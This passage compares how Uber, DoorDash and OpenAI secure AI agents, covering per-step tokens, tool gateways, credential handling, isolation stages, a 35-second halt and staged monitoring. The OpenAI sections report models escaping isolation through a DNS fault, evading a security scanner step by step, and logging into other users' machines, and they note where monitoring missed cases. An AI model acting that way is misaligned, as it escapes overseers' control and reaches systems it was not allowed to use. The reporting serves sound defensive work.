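Using a separate token for every step added little delay at Uber, though developers sometimes worry that it will slow agents down. In a production graph covering four days, 99 per cent of the company's token exchanges took less than 40 milliseconds. Five such exchanges would add less than a fifth of a second to processing an invoice. Mathew and colleagues do not measure the expected benefit of faster and more complete investigations.

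Thousands of Uber's agents use the system, but some older ones still have to move to the software that requests tokens automatically. Uber requires tool-level policies only for systems it considers high-risk. Its plans also include human approval and permissions that adapt to context, but Mathew and colleagues do not describe how approvals work now.

### Shared tool gateways at Uber and DoorDash

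Uber has more than 10,000 internal services, and writing a connector for each by hand would take years. Instead, a language model reads the services' technical definitions and writes the tool descriptions, according to *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, the Agentic AI Foundation's account of a conference talk by two Uber managers. Each service's owner decides which tools to offer and can correct the descriptions. Changes go through a pull request and a security scan.

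The gateway removes personal information from tool results. It also blocks attempts to change data in critical services and logs the calls it lets through. Developers can choose individual tools from a server and fix the value of an argument instead of leaving the model to generate it. Uber presents fixed values as a way to make agents more reliable, but they can also limit what an agent does. For example, the invoice company could fix the account its agent uses to pay suppliers, provided the gateway or the payment service enforced the value.

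Uber's agents complete 60,000 runs a week, and more than 1,500 agents are active each month. That averages roughly 40 runs a week per agent, compared with 2,000 invoices for the invoice agent, so many of the agents probably run only occasionally. The counts are rough, since the Agentic AI Foundation also reports thousands of active agents on just one of Uber's platforms.

*How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access* (Kodwani and Vlasov, 2026) describes a gateway that groups tools by the work they support. An outside vendor's connector may offer hundreds of tools when a job needs only five, so DoorDash selects the useful ones from several connectors and combines them in a bundle. A bundle for software developers might include tools for code, support tickets, system logs and documentation. The gateway shows an agent only the approved tools and checks the agent's permission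 again when it calls one.

DoorDash expects agents to choose tools better from these shorter lists, but gives no test results. A bundle is broader than a task scope because it is designed for a type of work, such as software development, and nothing in the account suggests that access ends with each task. Kodwani and Vlasov list short-lived credentials for a particular user, agent, task and tool as future work, along with cryptographic identities for agents.

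DoorDash's agents never hold raw credentials. The gateway stores them and adds the right one to each call:

| Work | Credential the gateway uses |
|---|---|
| Calling an internal DoorDash service | The verified identity of the caller |
| Reading an employee's documents or filing a ticket in their name | That employee's own authorisation |
| Automated work for a team | A short-lived credential that belongs to the team |
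| Calling a service that uses a company-wide key | A key that the agent cannot see |

The gateway logs the user, agent, tool and result of every call, so DoorDash can tell its agents apart even when they share a company-wide key.

An employee authorises each agent separately for each service. The first time an agent needs access, the gateway can pause the call, ask the employee to connect the service and then continue. This approval covers the connection, and later calls use the stored authorisation. Kodwani and Vlasov do not say whether any individual action needs a person's approval.

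More than 200 MCP servers and more than 30 agents and services use DoorDash's gateway, which handles millions of calls a week. DoorDash reports that the gateway authenticates, authorises and records every call that passes through it. This doesn't cover calls from an agent that connects to a service directly. DoorDash tries to prevent direct connections by making the approved route easier, and a team can register a new server in minutes.

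### OpenAI's controls from training to release

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026, after its models breached Hugging Face in July. The document covers the period from a model's training to its public release. OpenAI divides this period into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In the table, "alignment" means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and "classifiers" are programs that flag dangerous requests or actions.

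| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments with no live internet during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI's offices, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers' own settings | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

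In the research stage, OpenAI uses three layers of isolation: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the host computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out. This tests the isolation more rigorously than a yearly review would, although 日本時事新聞 does not report how often the attempts succeed.

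An enterprise agent is closer to a model in the second stage because it needs access to real systems. Before staff can use a new model outside isolation, OpenAI replays recorded work from Codex, its coding agent, to see how the model behaves. The invoice company could do the same with old invoices before replacing its model. OpenAI also requires most staff who use Codex to turn on Auto-Review, which checks risky actions and refers them back to the user. For persistent agents, which work over long periods, OpenAI uses agent identity and activity records as well as sandboxes and automatic review.

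OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that, immediately after the July breach, the company paused frontier research runs that could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then examined each type of work before letting it resume. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. An architect would take the same steps after mapping an agent's reach, without waiting for a breach.

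### The 35-second halt and the September escape

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, occurs because those servers briefly store the result of each permission check. If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output.

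The invoice agent makes one payment every 72 seconds, so it could make at most one more during a 35-second halt, but the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act.

An incident on 20 September shows how long the earlier steps can take. During a search task, an agent in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The published timeline does not show how much of that time passed before anyone gave the order to stop it.

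In August, OpenAI set a 30-minute limit for its most serious alerts, after which staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish that the alert was false. If the September alert belonged to this category, the job ran well past the limit. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route in two independent layers.

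OpenAI's account provides the most useful evidence of the five because it includes a failure and how long each response took. The isolation failed and the monitoring worked, but the response was slow. A company that tested only whether its monitor raised an alarm would have missed the slow response.

### What OpenAI's monitoring costs and catches

OpenAI monitors in stages to limit the computing power needed. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to read the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its total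 computing power this monitoring covers. By comparison, a fixed rule on bank accounts needs almost no computing power.

While OpenAI staff were using a model designed for long tasks, it got around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt its monitoring to evaluate whole sequences of actions.

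To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model detected that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines assigned to its user. It also tried to enter machines that belonged to other employees, but failed. No harm resulted, but the same behaviour could succeed on a network with weaker permissions. The replay used situations OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

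### The five deployments compared

"Unknown" in the table means that the company's account leaves the question open. The company may still have the control.

| Question | Salesforce | Stripe | Uber | DoorDash | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it sell what it describes? | Yes | No | No | No | It sells the models and Codex |
| What can the agents reach? | Business data and customer messages | Source code and selected tools, but no production services or real user data | Internal services whose owners offer tools | Approved tools from over 200 MCP servers | No live internet in frontier training; internet, Slack and code in staff use |
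| Whose credentials do they use? | Unknown | Unknown | Their own short-lived tokens, which also name the requester | The caller's, an employee's, a team's or the company's, through the gateway | Agent identities for persistent agents, otherwise unknown |
| How does it limit tools? | About 450 curated actions, which customers can extend | A small default set from nearly 500 | Selected tools, fixed arguments and blocked writes to critical services | Bundles for each type of work | Sandboxes and network limits |
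| What needs approval? | Some tasks, not specified | Every pull request | Unknown | First connection to a user's account; individual actions unknown | Risky Codex actions that Auto-Review refers to the user |
| How does it monitor chains? | Unknown | A web page for engineers; automatic checks unknown | Traces from the first requester to the last tool | A log of every call, with traces across systems | Automated review of whole sequences |
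| What has it measured? | No results reported | Over 1,300 merged pull requests a week | 99% of token exchanges under 40 milliseconds | Millions of calls a week | Monitoring overhead of about 20% |
| What does it claim without figures? | Agents stay predictable | Mistakes stay on one devbox | Investigations become easier | Shorter tool lists improve agents' choices | Other layers limit the harm if one fails |
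| What failures does it report? | Unknown | Unknown | Requests that staff could not trace to a person | Unknown | The September escape and the evaded security scanner |
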